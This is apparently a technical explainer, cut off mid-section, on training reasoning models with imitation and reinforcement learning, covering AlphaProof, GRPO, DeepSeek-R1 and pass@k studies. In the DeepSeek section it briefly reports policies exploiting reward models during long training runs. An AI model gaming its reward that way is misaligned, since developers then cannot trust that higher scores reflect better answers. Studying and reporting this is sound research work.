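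AlphaGo Zero is the best precedent for learning without human data, but Go came with exact rules, an exact score and a fast simulator. A system meant to discover science needs a world to experiment in, which Huang and Lin describe as "a world built to teach it". People would have to build that world and decide what to reward, so human knowledge could enter through its design, as it did through OpenAI Five's handcrafted rewards.

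Three of Silver's new colleagues also know the case for human data. Junhyuk Oh, Wojciech Czarnecki and Chris Apps (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'*) all worked with him on AlphaStar, whose developers found human data critical to good performance.

The practical argument for starting with human data is mostly about cost. Baker and colleagues argue that online recordings can provide a general starting point for tasks such as using a computer, where RL from scratch can be very hard and labelled demonstrations are scarce. When the recordings already exist and labelling them costs a few thousand dollars, training without them saves little money and may leave the system unable to reach its first reward. AlphaGo Master and AlphaStar also weaken the main argument against starting with human data, because both went far beyond the play they first imitated.

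Language is harder to learn without human data. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that programs that communicate only with each other would almost certainly not arrive at English. A system could in principle make discoveries in its own language, but it would still need human data to explain them to people. Current reasoning systems avoid this problem by starting from human text. Even DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which skipped SFT, began with a pretrained language model.

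## Training a system to reason with answers that can be checked

A mathematics problem can take the place of a game in training. A program checks each answer, so no person has to judge the attempts, and training can use millions of them, as in Go.

| | Go | Formal proof | Written solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | The board | The known facts and the goals still to prove | The problem and the text so far |
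| Action | A move | A proof step | A token |
| Result | A win or a loss | Whether a program accepts every step | Whether the final answer matches a known one |
| Source of difficulty | An opponent that improves too | The choice of problems | The choice of problems |

The last row is one place where the comparison fails. Self-play games stay close as the system improves, but a mathematics problem does not get harder. If the system's attempts at a problem all fail or all succeed, it learns nothing from them through RL.

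A correct answer is also weaker evidence of good reasoning than a win is of good play. Winning is the whole aim of a game, but a solution can reach the right number through false reasoning. One solution, for example, counted some course combinations twice and still arrived at the correct answer, 9. On a question with four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time, and when it is, RL reinforces whatever reasoning came before it.

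### AlphaProof: checking every step

Formal proof removes the problem of lucky answers. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean, a computer language for mathematics. A Lean proof is a series of commands called tactics, and Lean accepts it only if every logical step is valid.

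AlphaProof receives a reward of −1 for each tactic, so shorter proofs score higher. When a tactic splits a goal into parts, only the longest part counts. If one part needs three more tactics and the other needs five, the score from there is −5 rather than the total of −8. This rewards AlphaProof for dividing a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

Training had three stages.

1. Pretraining: a network with 3 billion parameters learned from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, with all Lean code removed.
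2. SFT: the network learned to imitate about 300,000 human proof steps from Mathlib, a public library of Lean proofs. (The 300,000 are pairs of a situation and a tactic, so the number of complete proofs is smaller.)
3. RL: the network guided a search for proofs of about 80 million formal statements and learned from the proofs it found.

SFT took about 10 TPU-days (a TPU is a Google chip for AI), while the main RL stage took about 80,000.

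People have written far too few Lean problems for RL on this scale. Hubert and colleagues therefore trained a version of the language model Gemini to translate about a million ordinary problems into Lean, producing many translations of each. This model's training began with about 2,500 problems that experts had translated by hand. On 50 representative Olympiad problems, its translations were correct only 60% of the time.

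Errors in translation do little harm here, because a mistranslated statement is still either true or false. AlphaProof tries to prove a statement in half of its attempts and to disprove it in the other half, so it can learn from a false statement too.

In place of an opponent, a program called the matchmaker chooses which statements AlphaProof attempts. It gives full weight to statements that are new or that AlphaProof solves only on some attempts. According to the settings in Hubert and colleagues' supplement, a statement still unsolved after eight attempts drops to a tenth of that weight, and one proved twelve times in a row drops to a thousandth. Once AlphaProof disproves a statement, the matchmaker never chooses it again. Each recent failure also increases the search in the next attempt by 17%.

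The network then learns to predict the tactics in only the proofs and disproofs it found, not those in failed attempts. This is imitation again, with the system's own verified successes as the demonstrations. Human proof steps still make up 10% of every batch during RL. Over a million training steps with 4,096 examples each, that amounts to about 1,400 passes through the human data, which presumably helps keep the network from forgetting what it learned from that data.

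None of the reported comparisons leaves out the human proofs, so the results don't show whether AlphaProof needed them. The proofs probably made early training much easier, because a tactic has to follow Lean's exact syntax and almost any random string of characters would fail.

### Practising on variants of one problem

If a long search doesn't solve a problem, AlphaProof can run RL again for that problem alone. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, including simpler versions, generalisations and possible intermediate results. A copy of the trained system then practises on these and the original. The easier variants provide rewards while every attempt at the original fails.

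The table shows how success rates rose with the computing power used on each problem. The Olympiad set has 258 past problems, none of them in geometry. The Putnam is a competition for undergraduates.

| Computing power per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
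| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Increasing the budget a thousandfold, from 12 hours to 500 days, added 15 to 17 percentage points. With the largest budget, AlphaProof solved 76% of the Olympiad problems in number theory and 73% in algebra, but only 20% in combinatorics. The translator was also weakest in combinatorics, where 33% of its Olympiad translations were correct, compared with 81% in algebra. A lack of faithfully translated practice problems may be part of the reason AlphaProof solved fewer combinatorics problems.

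At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that the systems took up to three days on some problems, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours each.

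The system also had help from experts, who translated the problems into Lean by hand, and from Gemini, which proposed 500 candidate answers for each problem that asked for an answer as well as a proof. AlphaProof disproved 99% of the wrong candidates for one problem and 98% for another, but only 7% for the hardest. The result is therefore better evidence that the system can prove formal statements than that it can sit the exam unaided.

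In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported that a language model had scored 35 points at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The models wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limit.

### GRPO: comparing answers to the same question

Most questions have no Lean version, but many have a known answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek used such questions to train two reasoning models, R1-Zero and R1, which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1*. A mathematics answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the reference and 0 otherwise, and a program had to pass a set of tests. A smaller check was whether the model put its reasoning and answer in the right places. Guo and colleagues left proofs out because their correctness is hard to determine. They also avoided reward models for reasoning because they had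 seen policies exploit them in long training runs.

The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the policy write a group of $G$ answers to the same question. With rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, answer $i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

This is the reward minus a baseline, as in REINFORCE, but the baseline is the group's average reward. Suppose the policy writes four answers and only one is right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training makes the right answer more likely and the other three less likely.

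| Right answers out of four | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | – |

A rare success therefore has a larger effect than a common one, and a group with identical rewards has no effect at all.

The full objective also limits how far the policy can move:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

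Here $\rho_i$ is the answer's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote it. The two probabilities differ because DeepSeek's policy wrote 8,192 answers at a time and then learned from them in 16 successive updates. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, the right answer in the example contributes at most $1.2 \times 1.73 = 2.08$, so the policy gains nothing by making it more than 1.2 times as likely. Guo and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 10, a very loose limit, in R1's first RL stage. They explain that a low value can cut off learning from many tokens, while a high one can make training unstable.

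The KL penalty was also weak, with $\beta$ at 0.001, and the current policy became the new reference policy every 400 steps. The penalty therefore limited how quickly the policy changed but didn't keep it close to the initial policy.

An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network to predict the final reward from a partial answer, as AlphaGo's value network predicted the winner from a position. This prediction is difficult for long solutions because the model may later reject what it has written so far. In a test on the MATH benchmark, PPO with its usual setting did considerably worse than GRPO, but it came close after careful tuning. GRPO's main advantages in that test were that it used fewer computing resources and was easier to tune.

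The group of answers also shows whether a question has the right difficulty. R1-Zero wrote 16 answers per question. If each is right with probability $p$, the chance that the group contains both right and wrong answers is $1-p^{16}-(1-p)^{16}$. This is almost 100% at $p = 0.5$ and 81% at $p = 0.1$, but 15% at $p = 0.01$ and 1.6% at $p = 0.001$. The model therefore almost never learns anything from a question far beyond its ability, but still uses computing power to answer it.

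### R1-Zero and the cold start

R1-Zero went from pretraining to reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when the most common of 16 answers to each problem was used. Training took 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, about 5.3 million in total. Over time the model wrote longer solutions, checked its work more often and tried alternative approaches, although nobody had trained it on demonstrations of these behaviors.

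However, R1-Zero had probably seen similar behaviour in pretraining. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the pretraining data exposed the model to many reasoning traces, and that some of the web pages contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI's models. R1-Zero shows that a strong pretrained model can learn to reason well without SFT, but not that it can do so without examples of reasoning.

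R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The reward did not discourage this, since a correct answer scored the same in any mixture of languages. The model was also weak at writing and general questions, which its RL training did not cover.

DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in four stages.

1. A cold start: SFT on several thousand worked solutions gave the model a readable style.
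2. RL on reasoning problems, with an extra reward for the share of words in the right language.
3. SFT on about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 were reasoning examples, for which DeepSeek sampled solutions from the previous stage's model and kept the correct ones. The rest covered other tasks, such as writing and translation.
4. RL on a mixture of checkable rewards and reward models. The rewards based on preferences applied only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward exploitation.

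The cold-start examples began as solutions generated by R1-Zero rather than as human demonstrations. A filter kept the readable solutions with correct answers. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. Guo and colleagues say they did this primarily to improve users' experience.

The table shows the scores at each stage. CNMO is a Chinese school mathematics competition, GPQA tests graduate-level science, IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers.

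| Model | AIME | CNMO | GPQA | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 75.8 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1 after the cold start | 59.0 | 58.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After the first RL stage | 74.0 | 73.9 | 70.7 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After the second SFT stage | 78.1 | 77.3 | 71.2 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| Final R1 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

SFT and the final stage made R1 a much better assistant, but the reasoning results were mixed. The final R1 slightly beat R1-Zero on AIME but scored 9 points lower on CNMO and 4 lower on GPQA. Training for readable text may explain some of the loss, since the language reward slightly lowered performance in a separate test. But the math competitions contain few problems (AIME has 30), and the two models differed in many other ways.

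### When to stop SFT

A developer who follows the usual order has to decide when imitation has done enough. The obvious choice is the checkpoint (a saved version of the model) with the highest score, but a high score can hide a lack of room for improvement. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, separate the two quantities:

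$$\text{final ceiling} = \text{score after SFT} + \text{the most that RL can add}$$

They estimated the ceiling by fitting an S-shaped curve to scores during RL and extending it to unlimited computing power. Their main model was Qwen2.5-7B. They used up to 889,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 as demonstrations and tested on 2,157 mathematics problems.

RL without SFT improved quickly at first, reaching about 71.5 points while SFT was still at 69.8, but then levelled off, with an estimated ceiling of 74.3. SFT alone improved more slowly but eventually reached 76.9, and RL after SFT raised the score further. The best time to switch from SFT to RL was when the loss on held-out solutions had stopped falling or had just begun to rise. Switching earlier lost some of the benefit of the demonstrations, and heavy overfitting during SFT gave RL a worse starting point.

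The amount of data mattered most for the ceiling after RL, and harder problems raised it further. This qualifies the earlier successes with a thousand examples or fewer, because a small set can produce a good score after SFT and still leave the model with a lower ceiling after RL. Across training sets, the lowest loss that SFT reached on held-out solutions reliably predicted the ceiling.

In the comparison with pure RL, the demonstrations came from a far larger model that had already been through RL, so SFT passed on discoveries that the small model would otherwise have had to make itself. The results don't show that SFT on human solutions would do as well. The ceilings are also extrapolations, and a different curve could give different values.

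Ding and colleagues also cite a warning by Kang and colleagues that overfitted models with high SFT scores may fail to improve during RL. In a hypothetical example, checkpoint A always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while checkpoint B solves every problem 40% of the time. A scores higher, 50% to 40%, but the answers within each of its groups all get the same reward, so GRPO can't improve it. Almost every group of 16 answers from B contains both right and wrong ones.

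Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, distinguishes A from B. At $k = 16$, A still scores 50% and B scores over 99.9%. A developer can measure pass@k for each candidate checkpoint with little compute before starting a long RL run.

Developers can also change the SFT loss itself. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes PEAR, which gives the tokens of a demonstration different weights in the loss. After the same amount of GRPO, models of several sizes did better when they had started with PEAR than with ordinary SFT. The score after RL is the one to compare, whichever method a developer uses.

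### Whether to mix the two stages

When every attempt in a GRPO group fails, the model gets no training signal from that question, but it could still learn from an expert's solution. Several methods from 2025 therefore combine imitation and RL in a single stage. LUFFY adds expert solutions to the groups, SRFT adds the imitation and RL losses together, HPT switches between the two losses depending on how often the model succeeds, and Prefix-RFT has the model continue from the beginning of an expert solution. Their papers report better results than SFT followed by RL.

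*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of that advantage to faults in the baseline. To save memory, training software often splits a batch into pieces and adds up their gradients before updating the model. Because of an error in one memory-saving mode of DeepSpeed, a widely used library, only the first piece's gradients had any effect. A second error, in the program OpenRLHF, gave every piece the same weight regardless of length, so each token in a 100-token piece would count nine times as much as each token in a 900-token piece.

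With both errors, SFT on Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.3 points over six tests. Fixing only the weights raised the average to 49.1, fixing only the gradients to 53.4, and fixing both to 54.0. A separate program without the errors gave 53.8, which is good evidence that the repair was correct. The mixed methods ran on software without the DeepSpeed error, so that error lowered only the baseline scores they were compared with.

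Poor settings had a similar effect. SRFT used a learning rate ten times lower for its SFT baseline, along with other changes. When Limozin and colleagues used the same settings, the model scored 5.5 points lower than with LUFFY's settings.

The next table compares the corrected baselines with the scores that the mixed methods' developers reported. All the methods used the same model and the same 46,000 problems.

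| Method | Average on six mathematics tests | Average on three other tests |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| SFT, then RL | 57.0 | 59.9 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 59.0 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 58.4 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |

Even with 50 RL steps instead of 500, SFT followed by RL beat the mixed methods on mathematics and used less computing power. But SRFT remained ahead on the three other tests, which cover science and general knowledge.

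The gap was much larger for Llama-3.1-8B, a general model that had seen little mathematical reasoning in pretraining. SFT followed by RL averaged 43.7, compared with 21.5 for the best mixed method. After SFT, the model began RL with about 60% of the possible reward, whereas the mixed methods began near zero and improved slowly.

Ding and colleagues independently found problems with mixing. SRFT's scores fluctuated 2.6 times as much as those of a stable RL method, and SRFT did not settle when it started from a model that had already completed SFT. Another mixed method, UPT, did very well on Qwen2.5-Math-7B but worse than plain GRPO on the general version of the same model. Given both studies, separate stages are the sensible default for mathematics. Some use of demonstrations during RL may still work, since AlphaProof improved steadily with a small share of human steps in its batches.

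### When a model should skip SFT

*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends SFT first when good expert data is available, because it is simpler and more stable, but warns that it may leave a model less able to generalise than RL would. A possible reason, according to Guo and colleagues, is that human solutions often leave out the checking and reconsidering that led to them, so a model that imitates them may be less likely to explore useful ways of reasoning.

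R1-Zero's strong results fit this explanation but don't establish it. After one RL stage, the version with a cold start scored 74.0 on AIME and R1-Zero scored 77.9. The runs differed in more than the cold start, since only one had the language reward. The cold-start examples also came from R1-Zero and included checking by design, so they lacked the fault that Guo and colleagues describe in human solutions.

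The difference between Llama and DeepSeek's base model suggests a practical test of whether a model needs SFT before RL. A developer can sample 16 answers from the base model to each of a few hundred training questions. If most questions get both right and wrong answers, RL can start at once, and SFT is needed only for a readable format. If nearly every question gets only wrong answers, the model first needs demonstrations or easier questions. If the results fall between these cases, the developer can do two short RL runs, one from the base model and one from the SFT model, to see which improves faster, though Ding and colleagues' results suggest that the model that improves faster at first may have a lower maximum performance.

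## Finding out what imitation and reinforcement each taught a reasoning system

A higher score after training shows that a model has improved, but not what it learned or at which stage. Researchers disagree about three questions, each of which needs its own test: whether RL adds ability or only makes existing ability reliable, whether imitation memorises while RL generalises, and why RL seems to do less damage to a model's older skills than imitation does.

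### Whether RL adds ability

Suppose a model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts. The chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds, called pass@k, is $1-(1-0.02)^k$, which is 2% for one attempt, 28% for 16 and 99% for 256. If RL raises the success rate to 80% per attempt, pass@1 on this problem rises by 78 percentage points, but pass@256 can barely rise. In this case, RL has made the model reliable at something it could already do. If the model had almost no chance of solving the problem in 256 attempts before RL but could solve it afterwards, pass@256 would rise too.

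Making exactly $k$ attempts gives a noisy estimate, so researchers usually make a larger number $n$ and count the $c$ correct ones. The estimate for one problem is then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Pass@$k$ is the share of possible sets of $k$ attempts that include at least one correct attempt. If one of four attempts is correct, three of the six possible pairs include it, so pass@2 is 0.5.

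Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied this test to mathematics, programming and problems with images. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the models they started from caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 Olympiad-level problems and tested it on 821 others.

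| RL steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

RL nearly tripled pass@1, but the model could solve about 43 fewer problems when given 256 attempts at each. AlphaGo's RL policy had narrowed in a similar way, which made it worse at guiding search than the imitation-trained policy it started from.

A large $k$ also gives a model more chances to reach the right number through bad reasoning. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the GSM8K problems that each model got right in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model to 23 of 25. Programming problems gave the same overall pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems,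 including all 19 that the RL-trained model solved.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined the 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The original model solved every one of them within 64 attempts. The problems were fairly easy for it, with 23.5% of single attempts succeeding, but the result agrees with Yue and colleagues'. Ordinary RL on mathematics seems mostly to raise the probability of solutions the model could already produce.

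There is weaker evidence that RL can do no more than this. Training ran for 450 steps of 128 problems each, or about 29 passes through the same 2,000 problems. By the end, pass@1 was 42.5% on the training problems and 28.3% on the test problems, so the model had partly overfit the training set. In a shorter comparison of six RL algorithms, pass@256 stayed within about 2 points of the base model's. Some of the narrowing may therefore come from training too long on too few problems.

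Yue and colleagues also tested a model trained by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. It beat its base model at both small and large $k$, so imitating a stronger teacher did add ability. They contrast RL on language models with AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and kept improving. A language model can continue a text in so many ways that it needs pretraining to reach any correct answer. Attempts that stray far from what it learned in pretraining are mostly nonsense, and RL makes them even less likely.

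### When RL found new solutions

Other experiments changed the problems or the reward. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured patterns on their tapes. The model had to write the factory as a program in a language the researchers had invented, so it couldn't have seen solutions in pretraining. On one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct had a pass@128 of zero.

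RL with a pass/fail reward made no progress, because every attempt scored zero. Rewarding programs for the share of test cases they passed helped at first, but almost none passed every case. Sun and colleagues then switched the partly trained model to the pass/fail reward. For about 450 steps it solved fewer than 1% of puzzles, and then its success rate rose suddenly to almost 100%.

A model that solves a puzzle once in 10,000 attempts would still have a pass@128 of zero 99% of the time. But at that rate, 450 training steps of 768 attempts each would produce about 35 successes. Going from one success in 10,000 to success on nearly every attempt is still, in practice, a new ability.

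Researchers have found other ways to supply the first successes. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), adding easier versions of a path-finding task to the training mixture enabled a model to learn the original task, which it had been unable to solve. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) used partial credit on a competition problem where a pass/fail reward had left the model at about 10%. The model then found valid solutions that differed from the reference. In the same study, however, another model trained with partial credit reached an average reward of about 0.6 without a single exact match.

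In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) combined demonstrations with reinforcement learning (RL). In each of three rounds, they found problems near the limit of what the model could solve in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and then ran the RL algorithm GRPO. Averaged over five models, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 test problems that the original models failed to solve, but failed to solve 38 that the originals solved.

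This is weaker evidence about RL than it looks, because the new ability may have come from the teacher's solutions. The ordinary RL also did surprisingly poorly, bringing Qwen2.5-7B to only 24% on MATH500 with one attempt, whereas Yue and colleagues' GRPO runs brought the same model to about 75%. The original models may also have missed some of the 226 problems by chance, since a problem with a success rate of one in 500 has a 60% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts. A second set of attempts by those models would show how many of the 226 they could have solved anyway.

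The studies with gains at large $k$ mostly started with problems the model almost never solved, then gave it partial credit, easier practice or a teacher's solutions. Yue and colleagues used only a pass/fail reward, and the base model could already solve 69% of the problems on their test within 256 attempts. Training length alone doesn't explain the difference. Sun and colleagues cite ProRL, a prolonged RL method, as having improved performance on puzzles where the base model did poorly, but longer training reduced pass@256 in Yue and colleagues' experiment.

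*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) suggests estimating before training how many groups of attempts will include a success with the new behaviour. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds with that behaviour, a run with 1,000 groups of 16 would produce about 16 such groups, and a run with 100,000 would produce about 1,600. In the paper's synthetic tasks, RL strengthened existing habits when the number of such groups was below a threshold and discovered the new behaviour when it was above. The models had at most 85 million parameters, and the fitted formula didn't predict results for new model sizes, so developers can't assume the same threshold for a large model.

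The solutions used in SFT also affect what RL can achieve. In *Select and Improve* (2026), some models learned to reason only forwards from the given information, some only backwards from the goal, and some both ways. After SFT, models that had learned both strategies chose between them at random, and RL taught them to choose the one that suited the problem. On longer problems, models with only one strategy levelled off at about 60% or 50%, because RL had no better strategy to select.

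A survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, reports a related result from other synthetic tasks. RL extended a model to new kinds of problem when SFT had taught the basic skills separately, but not when SFT had taught complete solutions. A developer who wants RL to take a model beyond the demonstrations may therefore do better to use SFT to teach separate skills that the model can combine.

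Reliability is valuable even when RL adds no new abilities. A base model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts is useful only if something can pick out the correct answer. A person who asks once and can't check the answer benefits much more from a high pass@1.

### Whether imitation memorises

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained models under one rule and tested them under another. They first gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B some supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then continued from that checkpoint with either more SFT or reinforcement learning (RL), using the same amount of compute for each.

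One task was a card game in which the model had to make 24 from four cards, using each card once. In training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10, so a king, a queen and two twos could give 10 + 10 + 2 + 2. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, so the same cards needed a different solution, such as 13 + 12 − 2 ÷ 2. The other task was to follow directions through city streets. Training used compass directions such as "north", while the test used relative ones such as "left". The prompt stated the rule each time.

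| Test under the changed rule | Starting checkpoint | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards shown as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation described in text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation with images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The card figures are success rates, and the navigation figures are the share of correct steps. Changes in appearance had similar effects. When the model was trained on New York routes and tested in other cities, RL raised its score from 16.7% to 77.8%, while more SFT lowered it to 11.1%.

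When the rules changed, the largest differences between SFT and RL came from SFT destroying abilities the model already had. The starting checkpoint could follow relative directions on 80.8% of steps, and further SFT almost eliminated that ability. Every demonstration used the same rule, so a policy could fit them equally well whether or not it used the rule in the prompt. RL's gains were smaller than SFT's losses, and on the card game they depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from a checker. Under the changed rule, RL added 0.48 points with one round of checking and 5.99 points with ten.

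The experiment also didn't show that RL can replace SFT. Without SFT, every RL run on the card game failed because the base model gave rambling answers that the checker couldn't score. After too much SFT, RL couldn't restore performance under the changed rule.

Later work suggests that much of the failure comes from how developers do SFT. The survey by Yu and colleagues reports that when Lin and colleagues (2025) used worked solutions with varied prompts, SFT could generalise better than RL. This fits the explanation above, because a policy that ignores the prompt makes mistakes in training if the prompts vary in ways that affect the answer. The survey also lists long reasoning traces, high-quality data and a strong base model as helpful.

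The amount of training also matters, but the evidence on its effect conflicts. According to the same survey, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that performance on unfamiliar tasks fell and then recovered as SFT continued, while Jin and colleagues (2025) found that it rose and then fell. The survey suggests that the studies' different tasks may explain this. A developer can't tell from one early checkpoint whether SFT will generalise, so it's better to test several.

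The strength of the model also affects the comparison. In *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) trained four models that take images as input, with SFT and RL data from the same source. The table gives average scores on four visual mathematics benchmarks, with the weakest starting model first.

| Model | Before training | SFT | RL with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
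| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3% | 33.0% | 31.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1% | 47.7% | 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5% | 49.6% | 47.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9% | 53.6% | 54.2% |

SFT did better than RL on the three weaker models, and SFT on 2,000 examples matched or beat RL on 20,000. On the strongest model, SFT on problems with images also carried over better to text-only problems. But the SFT data contained full solutions written by models with up to 32 billion parameters, while RL had only the answers to check against. The results therefore show that good solutions are valuable, especially to weaker models, but not that imitation would beat RL if both had equally informative data.

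### Why RL may forget less

Chu and colleagues' navigation result is partly a case of forgetting, since SFT removed an ability the checkpoint already had. Other studies have found losses on tasks less similar to the training task. Yu, He and colleagues cite work by Huan and colleagues in which SFT on mathematics made models worse at tasks that don't require reasoning, while the gains from RL carried over to such tasks.

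A likely reason is that RL trains on the model's own attempts, which researchers call on-policy data, while SFT usually trains on text written by a person or another model. The survey by Yu and colleagues cites *Retaining by Doing* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) among the studies that link forgetting to SFT on text from outside the model.

A calculation shows why the writer could matter. Suppose a model answers a type of question correctly in its own style 20% of the time and in an expert's style 0.1% of the time, and is wrong otherwise. The always-correct policy with the smallest KL divergence from the old policy drops the wrong answers and keeps the right ones in their old proportions. Its divergence is $-\ln 0.201$, or about 1.6. A policy that perfectly copies the expert's style is also always correct, but its divergence is $-\ln 0.001$, or about 6.9.

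RL tends towards the smaller change because it can reinforce only what the model writes. In 1,000 attempts, this model would produce about 200 correct answers in its own style and one in the expert's. SFT on the expert's answers pushes the model towards the expert's style from the first step. The model uses the same weights for many tasks, so a smaller change on the new task will presumably disturb the others less, although the calculation doesn't prove this.

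If the explanation is right, SFT on the model's own correct answers should also cause less forgetting. This comparison separates the effect of who wrote the training answers from the effect of the training method. According to the survey, some developers already replace expert demonstrations with the model's own correct answers, or have the model rewrite its failed attempts using the reference answer as a guide. Other methods reduce forgetting by giving more weight to examples that are already easy for the model.

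RL can still cause forgetting. In Minecraft, RL without a KL penalty seems to have erased skills before the policy could use them. The fall in pass@256 in Yue and colleagues' experiment is also a loss of ability, which a test with one attempt per problem would have missed. Training on the model's own attempts does little to preserve skills that those attempts never use.

Hu and colleagues report that RL after SFT recovers part of the performance lost on unfamiliar tasks during SFT, but can't fully restore it once SFT has overfitted. That is a reason to test older skills during SFT, while an earlier checkpoint is still available.

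### Comparisons to ask for

A reader can ask for four comparisons before accepting a claim about what either method taught a model.

- Equal data and compute: both methods should use the same questions, and the paper should state who wrote the SFT solutions. The compute should include the cost of generating attempts. One pass through 1,000 questions uses 1,000 solutions in SFT, but RL with groups of 16 has to write and score 16,000.
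- Large-$k$ sampling: the original and trained models should get the same number of attempts, and someone should read a sample of the correct answers to hard problems. A second set of attempts by the original model shows how much the result varies by chance. In a competition with 30 problems, one extra solution moves the score by 3.3 points.
- Changed rules: the test should change something that the prompt states and that the model has to use, such as the value of a king. The starting checkpoint needs the same test, because a low final score could mean either that training failed to teach the new case or that it destroyed an ability the model already had.
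- Old skills: the developer should retest tasks unrelated to the new training after each stage, with one attempt and with many. Testing only the finished model could hide damage from SFT that RL later repaired.

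## Applying the method where only people can judge the result

Most requests to a chatbot have no single correct answer. When contractors sorted the prompts that customers sent to an early OpenAI model, about 57% asked for new text or ideas, and only about 18% were classification or question answering. No program can check whether a story is good, so training has to rely on people's judgement.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the two-stage method for requests where only people can judge the result in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They started from GPT-3, a pretrained language model with up to 175 billion parameters, and called the result InstructGPT.

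1. About 40 contractors, most of whose work was in English, wrote good answers to prompts. GPT-3 learned to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. For another set of 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine model answers to each. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned from the rankings.
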